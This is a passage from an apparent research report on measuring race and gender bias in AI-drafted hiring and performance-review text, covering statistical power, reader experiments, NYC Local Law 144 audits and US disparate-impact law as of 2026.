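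Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results show how the two kinds of test can differ. Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092, which just excludes zero before correction for multiple testing. The equivalence test also succeeded, because the data ruled out a gap above 0.084 and the margin was 0.090. Black names probably have a small advantage, and it is almost certainly smaller than the margin.

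The original ranking data were too imprecise, with a standard error of 0.090 places and a minimum detectable effect of 0.25, compared with a margin of only 0.067. Adding 12,000 placements made it possible to rule out gaps above 0.052 places. But the analysis behind this figure has no term for names, so strictly the result applies only to the names used.

The margin is the most debatable part of an equivalence test. Vohra and Ravikiran took theirs from the gaps that Lukk published for charitable aid. This suits their question of whether those gaps also appear in hiring, but it doesn't show that a smaller gap is harmless. For written reviews, a sensible margin would depend on how much a difference in wording changes readers' decisions.

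Very large experiments have the opposite problem, because the standard error becomes so small that almost any difference is significant. With 100,000 pairs and a correlation of 0.8, the minimum detectable effect is below 0.006 standard deviations. Nghiem and colleagues found significant differences in summary length between groups for all four models, but the largest was only about 0.05 standard deviations, and they rightly call such gaps negligible. A p-value alone does not measure the size of a gap, so a report should always give that size and its interval.

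### The teaching applications and the surgery letters

In the experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, each of the 801 teaching applications had two versions for every race. The ratings varied randomly by around 0.5 points. If that figure is a standard deviation and this variation was the only source of error, the experiment could detect a racial gap of about 0.05 points. If the true gap also varied between applications, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.07 points. Both figures are consistent with the researchers' statement that they had enough power to detect a gap of 0.1 points.

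The number of names did not limit this experiment's power much either. With 40 full names for each race, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.03 points if names within a group differed by 0.05 points. The researchers clustered their standard errors by application, which does not account for differences between names, but their separate analysis with name effects gave nearly the same gaps.

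The experiment produced 44 estimates, with three racial comparisons and one gender comparison for each of eleven models. Chance alone would make about two of them significant, but it would not make most of them favour women and minority applicants. However, the estimates are not independent evidence, because every model rated the same applications under names from the same lists.

The experiment by Mao and colleagues was much smaller, with 30 pairs of surgery letters and one name per gender. Its minimum detectable effect was 0.53 standard deviations of the difference within a pair. For agentic words, that is about 0.38% of the text, or slightly more than one word in a 305-word letter. The letters averaged only six or seven agentic words, so the experiment would usually have missed a gap of 10%. It would have needed nearly 150 pairs to detect a gap of 0.27 standard deviations, about the size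 that Wan and colleagues found for agentic sentences in ChatGPT's letters.

The significant differences that Mao and colleagues found are no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 30 measures in each round, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0017. The smallest p-values were 0.005 with the names Hannah and Eric and 0.003 with the name Alex. None of the differences is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure either.

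More letters for Hannah and Eric would not have reduced the uncertainty from using only one name per gender. If names of the same gender differ by 0.05 standard deviations, a test with one name per gender cannot reliably detect a gender gap below about 0.2, and it cannot estimate how much names differ. The round with Alex avoids this problem because both letters in a pair use the same name. Neutral names with different pronouns are therefore an easy check for gender bias, but there is no equivalent for race.

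## Evidence on whether biased wording changes decisions

Biased wording harms an employee only if it changes what a reader decides. Experiments show that one blunt criticism in a letter lowers readers' ratings. The evidence on subtler wording is weaker, and nobody seems to have studied whether a gap in the wording of performance reviews leads to a gap in promotions.

### Experiments on readers of letters

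In 2009, Madera and colleagues found that applicants whose letters contained more communal language were rated less hireable. But these were real letters, so the readers may have been reacting to something else in them.

An experiment that changes only the wording avoids this problem. In 2018, Madera and colleagues gave each of 305 professors a letter for an applicant to a faculty job. The letters were identical except for the applicant's gender and one sentence about the applicant's promise as a researcher. The professors rated the applicant's competence in research and teaching from 1 to 7.

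| Sentence in the letter | Average research rating |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.78 |
| Irrelevant remark about skiing and photography | 3.96 |
| Faint praise | 3.52 |
| Hedge | 3.43 |
| Criticism | 2.89 |

The criticism lowered the research rating by 0.89 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect for one sentence. The hedge lowered it by 0.35 points. Madera and colleagues report that this drop was reliable, but their averages hardly support this, because the drop is only about 1.6 standard errors and is close to the drop for faint praise, which they treat as no different from the neutral sentence. The hedge was also much stronger than a word like "seems", because the writer was "uncertain" whether the applicant could become one of the best researchers.

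Ratings for teaching did not reliably change, so the professors seem to have applied each doubt only to the skill it concerned. The effects did not differ reliably between male and female applicants. If readers penalise everyone equally for doubt raisers, a gap between groups comes from how often writers use them for each group. The experiment did not vary race, and there seems to be no direct replication.

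Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, tested how different kinds of praise affect hiring decisions. They showed 514 academic economists a candidate named Julia or Thomas, with three versions of the last paragraph of a reference letter: one stressing natural ability, one stressing hard work (the "grindstone" version) and one neutral. The economists chose the version that would make them most likely to offer an interview. In a second experiment, 959 online participants with degrees hired one of three candidates with different letters, and earned more if their hire did well in a quiz.

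| Letter chosen | Economists, female candidate | Economists, male candidate | Online, female candidate | Online, male candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 60.8% | 56.2% | 60.7% | 54.5% |
| Grindstone | 20.9% | 25.9% | 28.0% | 31.5% |
| Neutral | 18.3% | 17.9% | 11.3% | 14.0% |

The economists clearly preferred the ability letters, but the study's design forced them to choose. When they rated their chance of inviting the candidate with each letter, the median was 9 out of 10 for all three letters. Wording may therefore affect the choice between nearly equal candidates without keeping a strong candidate from getting an interview.

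Hochleitner and colleagues also asked 506 other economists to choose a letter for the same candidate, then simulated hiring by matching their letters with the recruiters' choices. Women were 1.1 percentage points more likely than men to be hired. Recruiters' preference for women with the same letter added 3.1 points, and weaker letters subtracted 2.0. When the letters came only from economists who did not know the research on gender in their profession, the letters lowered women's chances by 7.4 points. In the online experiment as a whole, however, the letters slightly helped women. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect of wording on real invitations, because it counts a candidate as hired only if the letter is the recruiter's favourite of the three.

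### When one model scores what another wrote

A company could also have a model read the reviews. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with their four-sentence résumé summaries, in which only the last sentence is evaluative. The model Gemma wrote all 40,000 summaries, with eight names for each combination of résumé and job. Gemma and GPT-4o-mini scored each applicant's fit from 1 to 10, based on the résumé, the whole summary or only the last sentence.

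The table shows how often two names on the same application led to different outcomes when the pass mark was 6.

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the models scored résumés, some racial groups consistently did better than others. When they scored only the fourth sentence, this pattern disappeared or became negligible, but individual outcomes changed more often. The more the fourth sentences of applications differed in how agentic they sounded, the more their scores tended to differ, so the wording probably influenced the scoring model.

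Much of this instability has little to do with race or gender. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the fourth sentence unusually strongly, repeating the request with the same name did too. Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each request twice and sending the unstable cases to a person. The facts in the summary also helped stabilize GPT-4o-mini's outcomes, which were slightly more stable with the whole summary than with the résumé.

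### People who follow a biased model's advice

Companies often rely on human review as a safeguard, as the insurance company does when managers edit and sign the drafts. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased model. They recruited 528 online participants to screen male candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The résumés signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural groups.

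Without advice, participants chose more White than non-White candidates in 49% of rounds for high-status jobs. The researchers then added recommendations that they presented as coming from an AI system. The figure rose to 90% when the system recommended only White candidates for these jobs and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Participants also followed milder bias, favouring White candidates 75% of the time when the advice favoured them about 74% of the time.

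Distrusting the advice only partly protected participants from its influence. Those who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the system recommended only non-White candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices about 13 points less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

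The design made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, and choosing three meant favouring one group, so participants could follow the system's advice without choosing a clearly worse candidate. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience. The result does not show that a recruiter would pass over a clearly better candidate on a model's advice. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether people amplify or reduce a model's bias.

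Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough. Managers at the insurance company have an advantage over the participants because they know the employee. But a manager sees only the draft for Lakisha and cannot know that the same notes would have produced a warmer one for Emily. Asking the committee to justify its ratings might help more. Madera and colleagues cite an experiment by Morgan and colleagues in which readers of reference letters showed less gender bias when they had to explain their ratings.

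### Bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144

Laboratory experiments can't show what happens when companies use these tools on real people. New York City's Local Law 144 was supposed to provide some of this information. It forbids employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

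The audit reports the rate at which a tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people instead, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median. It then calculates adverse impact ratios from these rates. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to act on a low one. These statistics do not apply to a chatbot that writes only prose.

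Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that comparing the share of each group that scores above the median is a poor way to detect bias. If half of each group scores above the median, the ratio of those shares is 1, which indicates no bias, even if nearly everyone in the top tenth is White and the employer interviews only that tenth.

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so those that posted nothing did not necessarily break it.

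In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. None dealt only with promotion. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the ratios in their smaller collection were above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below it. Both findings can be true because a single audit reports many ratios.

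The data behind the ratios are often poor. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. If these applicants all belonged to whichever group an auditor was checking, and the tool had rejected them all, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. That is an extreme assumption, but the share is still 28% if these applicants have the same mix of race and sex as the others. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Some auditors used invented data, and in at least one case a random-number generator produced the scores.

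In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the review covered July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary. It adds that the city received only two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, explains that applicants often don't know a tool has screened them, and that the city struggles to spot violations by employers who disclose nothing.

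### Why selection rates and paired tests can disagree

Gaebler and colleagues used selection rates on the teaching applications to measure how often real applicants were selected, whatever the reason, and paired tests to isolate the effect of the name.

A tool can pass a paired test and still have unequal selection rates. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes names, pronouns and other clear signs of identity before rating anyone. Changing the name could not affect its ratings, but if it marked people down for career breaks, and women had taken more of them, it would select fewer women. A tool can also fail the test and have equal selection rates. This could happen if a model favoured Black names but Black employees' managers had written grudging notes, and the two effects cancelled out.

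Selection rates can also hide gaps at earlier stages. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. The ratio of the two sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time ones. These figures do not explain the gaps, since men and women may have differed in experience or in the hours they wanted.

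*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144's rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. A paired test of the insurance company's chatbot would cover only the tool.

### From one sentence to a promotion

To estimate roughly how differences in wording might affect promotion rates, suppose the chatbot's drafts contain criticism and hedges more often for people with Black names than for people with White names, by the same margins that Madera and colleagues found between letters for women and men.

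| Link | Figure used | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts with a criticism | 14% for Black names, 10% for White names | Measured in human letters by gender, assumed here |
| Share of drafts with a hedge | 20% for Black names, 15% for White names | Measured in human letters by gender, assumed here |
| Managers leave these sentences in | Always | Assumed |
| Effect of a criticism on the reader's rating | −0.73 standard deviations | Measured with professors, assumed for the committee |
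| Effect of a hedge on the reader's rating | −0.29 standard deviations | Measured with professors but uncertain, assumed for the committee |
| Chance of promotion with neither sentence | 20%, for ratings above a fixed bar | Assumed |

If ratings follow a bell curve and no draft contains both kinds of sentence, employees with Black names are rated about 0.04 standard deviations lower on average. The committee would then promote 17.5% of employees with White names and 16.6% of those with Black names, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. If hedges have no effect on readers, the gap falls to 0.6 points. It would also shrink if managers deleted some of the sentences. It would reverse if the model withheld criticism from Black employees, as the experiments on essay feedback suggest it might.

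A few people are affected much more than the average. An employee whose review contains the criticism has about a 6% chance of promotion instead of 20%. For someone like Lakisha, the harm depends on whether she is one of the few extra employees whose reviews contain the criticism.

The company could hardly detect this gap in its promotion records, because it would need about 26,000 employees in each group for 80% power. Detecting the difference in hedges would take about 900 drafts per group, even without pairing. The company could also measure its own committee's reactions instead of relying on the professors', by giving members old reviews with and without such a sentence and comparing their ratings.

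## How disparate-impact law would judge a generated evaluation

An employee who loses a promotion at the insurance company could sue for disparate impact even if nobody there meant to treat her differently. The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the jobs well, and both excluded Black workers more often than White ones. The Supreme Court held that the company had violated Title VII, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

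Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that would narrow the theory, describes the three steps of a claim:

1. The employee shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
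3. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An employee who wins can get back pay and a court order to change the practice, but not the compensatory and punitive damages that the 1991 Act provides for intentional discrimination. No court seems to have applied these steps to a performance review that a language model drafted, so older cases about tests and supervisors are the best guide.

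### Whether a draft review counts as an employment practice

The closest precedent is *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Texas, applied for four supervisory jobs, and the bank gave each one to a White applicant. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on the judgement of supervisors who knew the candidates. It argued that disparate impact applied only to objective requirements such as tests and diplomas.

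All eight justices who took part rejected the argument that subjective judgements are exempt from disparate-impact law. Such an exemption would let an employer escape *Griggs* by adding an interview to its test. The Court also recognised that supervisors who do not intend to discriminate may still act on unconscious stereotypes.

A generated review is more like the judgement of Watson's supervisors than like Duke Power's test, because it has no score and nobody at the insurance company can name the criteria that produced a particular sentence. After *Watson*, a court is unlikely to exempt the review from disparate-impact law on those grounds.

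The company might also argue that the chatbot only suggests wording and that the manager who signs the review is its real author. But employees can challenge the manager's judgement as a practice under *Watson*. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, define a selection procedure broadly enough to include informal interviews. If the promotion committee bases its decisions on the reviews, the reviews probably count as a selection procedure regardless of who wrote them.

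The manager's signature matters more for causation. Managers who rewrite most drafts may have caused any gap in the final reviews themselves, whereas the chatbot is more likely to be the cause if they sign nearly everything unchanged. Study participants followed a biased system's hiring recommendations, which suggests that a signature alone is weak evidence of independent judgement.

The employee also has to identify the practice she is challenging. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were not White, while most employees in other jobs were White. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough because the workers had to link the disparity to a specific practice. Similarly, Lakisha could not win by showing only that the insurance company has few Black managers.

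Lakisha could challenge the chatbot's drafting, the signed reviews or the committee's decisions. Under the 1991 Act, she could also challenge the whole process as one practice if she showed that its parts could not be separated for analysis. A company that keeps the notes, the drafts and the final reviews makes the parts easier to separate. Those records might show that the managers caused the gap, or they might be her best evidence against the chatbot.

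Fair promotion totals would not necessarily protect the company. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), state employees had to pass a written test to be considered for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the White candidates passed. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all White candidates. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this final result was no defence, because Title VII protects each individual whom the test excluded.

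However, a court could decide that *Teal* does not apply, because the test in that case was a barrier, while a review is one of several things a committee might weigh. The case would apply much more clearly if the company used the reviews to draw up a shortlist and the committee considered nobody else.

A shared chatbot may also make it easier for employees to sue as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, partly because the company had left pay and promotion decisions to local managers and no common practice connected those decisions. If every manager uses the same chatbot with the same instructions, employees can point to that as a common practice.

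### How large the disparity must be

Title VII sets no minimum size for a disparity. Regulators and courts use both the four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance, and the two can give opposite results.

Whether an employer passes the four-fifths rule depends heavily on how many people it selects. Suppose the committee rates employees on their reviews, the ratings follow a bell curve, and the average for Black employees is 0.1 standard deviations lower than for White employees. The table shows what happens if everyone above a fixed rating gets a promotion.

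| White employees promoted | Black employees promoted | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| 20% | 17.3% | 0.87 |
| 5% | 4.05% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 |

The gap in ratings is the same in every row, but only the last ratio is below 0.8. A small shift in the average changes the share of people above a cutoff by a larger proportion when the cutoff is near the top end of the bell curve. The same chatbot could therefore pass the rule when the company awards routine pay rises and fail it when the company picks a few future executives. The effect of criticism and hedges estimated earlier gives promotion rates of 17.5% and 16.6%, a ratio of 0.95, which would pass easily.

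The ratio also ignores the number of people. Suppose an employer selects 60% of one group and 50% of another. The ratio is 0.83, which passes. The usual significance test divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, p is the rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 1,000 people in each group, z = 0.10/0.0222 ≈ 4.5. If the employer's practice affected both groups equally, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 times. With 100 people in each group, the same rates give a z of only 1.4. Courts often look for a gap of more than two or three standard errors, a benchmark from 1977 Supreme Court cases.

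A mid-sized company is more likely to have the opposite problem. If it promotes 80 of 400 White employees and 15 of 100 Black employees, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the difference is not statistically significant (z = 1.1). Promoting one more Black employee would raise the ratio to 0.80, enough to pass. The Uniform Guidelines allow for both situations. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

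The result can also depend on which outcome the employer counts. If the employer used the reviews to choose whom to lay off, and kept 97% of its White employees and 93% of its Black ones, the ratio for keeping a job would be 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold, but Black employees would be more than twice as likely to lose their jobs (7% compared with 3%).

### Why a model that ignores names can still have a disparate impact

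A paired test misses effects that do not depend on the name, such as the penalty for career breaks mentioned earlier. For this reason, Gaebler and colleagues call it a typically conservative measure of disparate impact.

Suppose the insurance company deletes every name before the notes reach the chatbot and restores the names afterwards. The paired difference D is then zero. But the chatbot writes more impressive reviews from detailed notes than from brief ones, and managers in the company's call centre keep brief notes while other managers keep detailed ones. A quarter of the White employees and three-quarters of the Black employees work in the call centre. If the committee promotes 20% of the people with detailed notes and 10% of those with brief ones, it promotes 17.5% of White employees and 12.5% of Black employees. The ratio of the Black promotion rate to the White rate is 0.71, although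 neither the chatbot nor the committee has responded to anyone's race.

Whether the chatbot caused this disparity depends on what happened without it. If managers who wrote their own reviews filled the gaps from memory, and the committee promoted 18% of call-centre staff, the rates would have been 19.5% and 18.5%, a ratio of 0.95. Most of the disparity would then come from the chatbot. If the committee had always promoted 10% of call-centre staff, the cause would be something else, perhaps the managers' note-taking or how the company assigns people to the call centre. Lakisha would have to challenge that practice instead.

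Finding a difference in a paired test is not enough for a disparate-impact claim, because promotion rates may still be equal across groups. If the rates differ, the test can provide evidence of causation that is otherwise hard to get.

To look for disparities like the call centre's, the company would have to run its employees' real notes through the chatbot, have people score the drafts, and compare the scores across groups. Any gap could reflect real differences in performance as well as unfair effects of the tool, which is why the law has a second step.

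### Job-relatedness and business necessity

The company would probably say that performance reviews are obviously about the job, and that the chatbot saves its managers time. Both points may be true, but the first only justifies having reviews. It does not justify using a tool that turns brief notes into weak reviews, if that feature causes the disparity.

A court may closely examine the evidence for a selection method, as the Supreme Court did in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill had tried to justify its employment tests by comparing workers' scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court found the study inadequate, in part because the supervisors' standard was so vague that nobody could tell what they had been judging.

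The insurance company would repeat this mistake if it defended the chatbot by showing that favourable drafts go to employees their managers rate highly. The chatbot writes the drafts from the managers' notes, so the agreement would prove little. It would be better to check whether favourable drafts predict something the managers do not judge, such as how often an employee's settlements need correcting or how well employees perform after promotion.

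Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can validate a selection method by showing that its results correlate with job performance, that its content represents important parts of the job, or that it measures characteristics the job requires. The second approach seems the most natural for a written review. The company could list a claims handler's main duties and check whether the drafts cover them accurately and in proportion to what the notes contain.

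Validation is a heavy burden for a company of this size. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation for the first validation method, 19 for the second and 25 for the third.

If changing only the name changes the draft, no study can show that the difference reflects performance, because the performance is identical. But the company has to justify the practice as a whole, and a court might find a useful tool job-related despite a small flaw. The flaw would then matter most at the third step, where the employee can argue that the company could have used the same tool without the flaw.

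### Less discriminatory alternatives

Paired tests are well suited to comparing alternatives. The company could run the same notes through the chatbot with its present instructions and with revised ones, then compare the gaps between names, the accuracy of the drafts and the time managers spend correcting them. Alternatives include removing names before drafting and requiring the draft to include every achievement and problem in the notes.

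Removing names is easy, so the company would find it hard to explain refusing to do it if names were causing the gap. Removing them would not help in the call-centre example, where a better alternative might be a standard form that prompts every manager to record the same kinds of information.

An alternative has to apply to everyone. The company could not instruct the chatbot to write more kindly about Black employees, because that would be disparate treatment. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race.

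Under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the insurance company would be safer changing the chatbot before the reviews begin in December than discarding finished reviews in the spring because of who would be promoted. In that case, New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit. But the Court left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

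### The federal dispute over disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to end inquiries into disparate impact, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). The Justice Department quotes the order's objection that disparate-impact theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination where outcomes differ between groups.

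The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further in an opinion of 9 June 2026 answering a question from the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The office accepts that disparate-impact claims exist but would confine them to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The table compares its three proposed limits with the established approach.

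| Issue | Established approach | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Business necessity | The employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Selection methods are presumptively job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones fail |
| Causation | The employee must show that a particular practice causes the disparity | The employee must also give specific facts to support this at the start of the case |
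| Alternatives | The employee needs one only if the employer has justified the practice | The employee must always prove one, and it is not enough if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

Under the first limit, the insurance company could probably justify its chatbot by showing that it saves time. Under the second, Lakisha would need evidence about the drafts before she could use the lawsuit to obtain the company's records. An outside paired test of the same model might help, but it would not include the company's own instructions. Under the third, removing names would be a stronger alternative than switching models, because the company could dispute the other model's cost and quality.

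The opinion's main argument is constitutional. If employers can be liable for statistical gaps, they will make decisions based on race to avoid them, and the government may not pressure employers to do what it could not do itself. New Haven is the opinion's leading example. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The opinion applies the same reasoning to Title VII.

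A group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes their arguments in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that Title VII has always forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that refers to effects. They say the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined and ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of claim. They also consider *Callais* irrelevant because it concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts.

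The former officials have a strong argument about business necessity. In *Wards Cove*, the Court left employees with the burden of persuasion on whether a practice was justified, and Congress deliberately moved that burden to the employer in 1991. A presumption that selection methods are job-related moves much of it back to the employee. The opinion's case for strict proof of causation is stronger, because the statute requires the practice to cause the disparity and Congress left the causation part of *Wards Cove* in place.

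Whether the Constitution ever allows an employer to treat people differently by race for fear of a disparate-impact suit is still an open question, which the Court declined to decide in *Ricci*. The former officials object that the opinion cites no evidence that the established approach pressures employers into race-based decisions. New Haven did make such a decision, but one city's conduct does not show how often employers do so.

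The two sides also disagree about what the opinion would mean for AI. The former officials describe disparate impact as "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems for unjustified barriers. They think the opinion would let employers use AI tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. One concern in the opinion is that the cost of validation discourages employers from trying new methods.

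The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would extend protection on one point, because it rejects some legal scholars' argument that White people and men cannot bring disparate-impact claims. It cites *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII sets the same standard for majority and minority plaintiffs. *Ames* concerned disparate treatment, but its reasoning would be hard to limit to disparate-treatment cases. Since many recent models slightly favour women and minority candidates, the person who sues over a generated evaluation might be a White man.

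The opinion also treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company that rewrites its chatbot's instructions because the drafts vary with the employee's name seems safe on either view, since it is removing an effect of race. The risk would be much greater for a company that tries several sets of instructions and keeps the one that produces the most promotions for Black employees.

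### What binds courts and what binds agencies

Courts are bound by Title VII and the Supreme Court's decisions, not by the executive order or the Justice Department's opinion. Husch Blackwell explains that the opinion cannot amend the statute or override precedent, although a judge may find its arguments persuasive. Executive branch agencies customarily treat such opinions as controlling, so this one strongly affects which cases the government brings and what guidance it gives.

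Agencies have already acted on it. In July 2026, the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The Office of Legal Counsel had criticised the agency's advice on that subject.

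The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines in two stages. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected final action on the interpretive parts for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The record-keeping requirements need a separate proposal and a public comment period. The agency sent the planned rescission to the White House for review in October (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). It seems not to have published a final rule as of early December 2026, but the projected date has passed, so employers should check the Federal Register.

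Rescinding the guidelines would remove the EEOC's instructions for validating a selection method and the protection employers gained by following them, but disparate impact would remain part of Title VII. According to the agency's plan, other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Courts could also continue to use the four-fifths rule and the validation standards, since the reasoning behind them doesn't depend on the EEOC. The National Law Review considers it an open question whether courts will, and advises employers to keep their validation records.

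Private employees can still sue. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can go to court even if the agency declines to pursue the case. The law firm Ogletree Deakins expects private lawyers to handle more of these cases as the federal government pulls back. The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending suit over AI hiring software, have brought disparate-impact claims.

Ogletree Deakins also warn employers that their statistics can still matter. Five federal departments dropped disparate-impact liability from their rules for organisations that receive federal money, but said that unequal outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination. A promotion gap that the insurance company cannot explain could therefore interest the government even under its narrower view of the law.

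### State rules

States have their own discrimination laws, and neither the executive order nor the Justice Department's opinion limits them. State rules on automated decisions are new and change often, so a company needs to check the current text in every state where it has employees.

New York and New Jersey strengthened disparate-impact protection as the federal government withdrew, Law360 reported in February 2026. New York wrote disparate impact into its state Human Rights Law, so workers there no longer depend on how courts read older wording. New York City's audit requirement under Local Law 144 is separate. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact regulations that also address automated tools.

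Colorado is the hardest state to plan for. Its legislature passed a broad law in 2024 on AI in important decisions, including employment, then postponed it to June 2026 and continued to consider changes. A company with staff there should check which version applies and when.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline if the use has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for these purposes. Because the amendment covers promotion and refers to effects, the insurance company could not defend its chatbot in Illinois merely by showing that it did not intend to discriminate.

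California's regulations, which took effect in October 2025, come closest to settling whether a manager's signature matters. They cover computer systems that make employment decisions or help people make them, which could easily include a chatbot that drafts reviews for a promotion committee. They also make an employer's testing for bias relevant to a claim or a defence, including how recent and thorough the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. A paired test could therefore help the insurance company in California if the company corrected the problems it found, and hurt the company if it found a gap and kept using the same instructions.

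## Paired tests as evidence of disparate treatment

A chatbot that writes a different review when only the name changes fits the definition of disparate treatment better than that of disparate impact, because it does not handle the two names neutrally. Title VII forbids discrimination "because of" race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about gay and transgender employees, the Supreme Court explained that courts apply those words by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A paired test follows the same procedure. Disparate treatment claims may become more important because the Justice Department's opinion narrows only disparate impact.

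### Whether a treatment claim needs a motive

Courts usually require proof of intent as well as causation. Sometimes a rule written into the software can prove intent. Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Administration’s War on DEI Will Enable AI-Powered Job Discrimination* describes the EEOC's settlement with iTutorGroup, which had programmed its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. Nobody at the insurance company wrote a rule like that. The managers wanted to save time, and the model has no motive in the ordinary sense.

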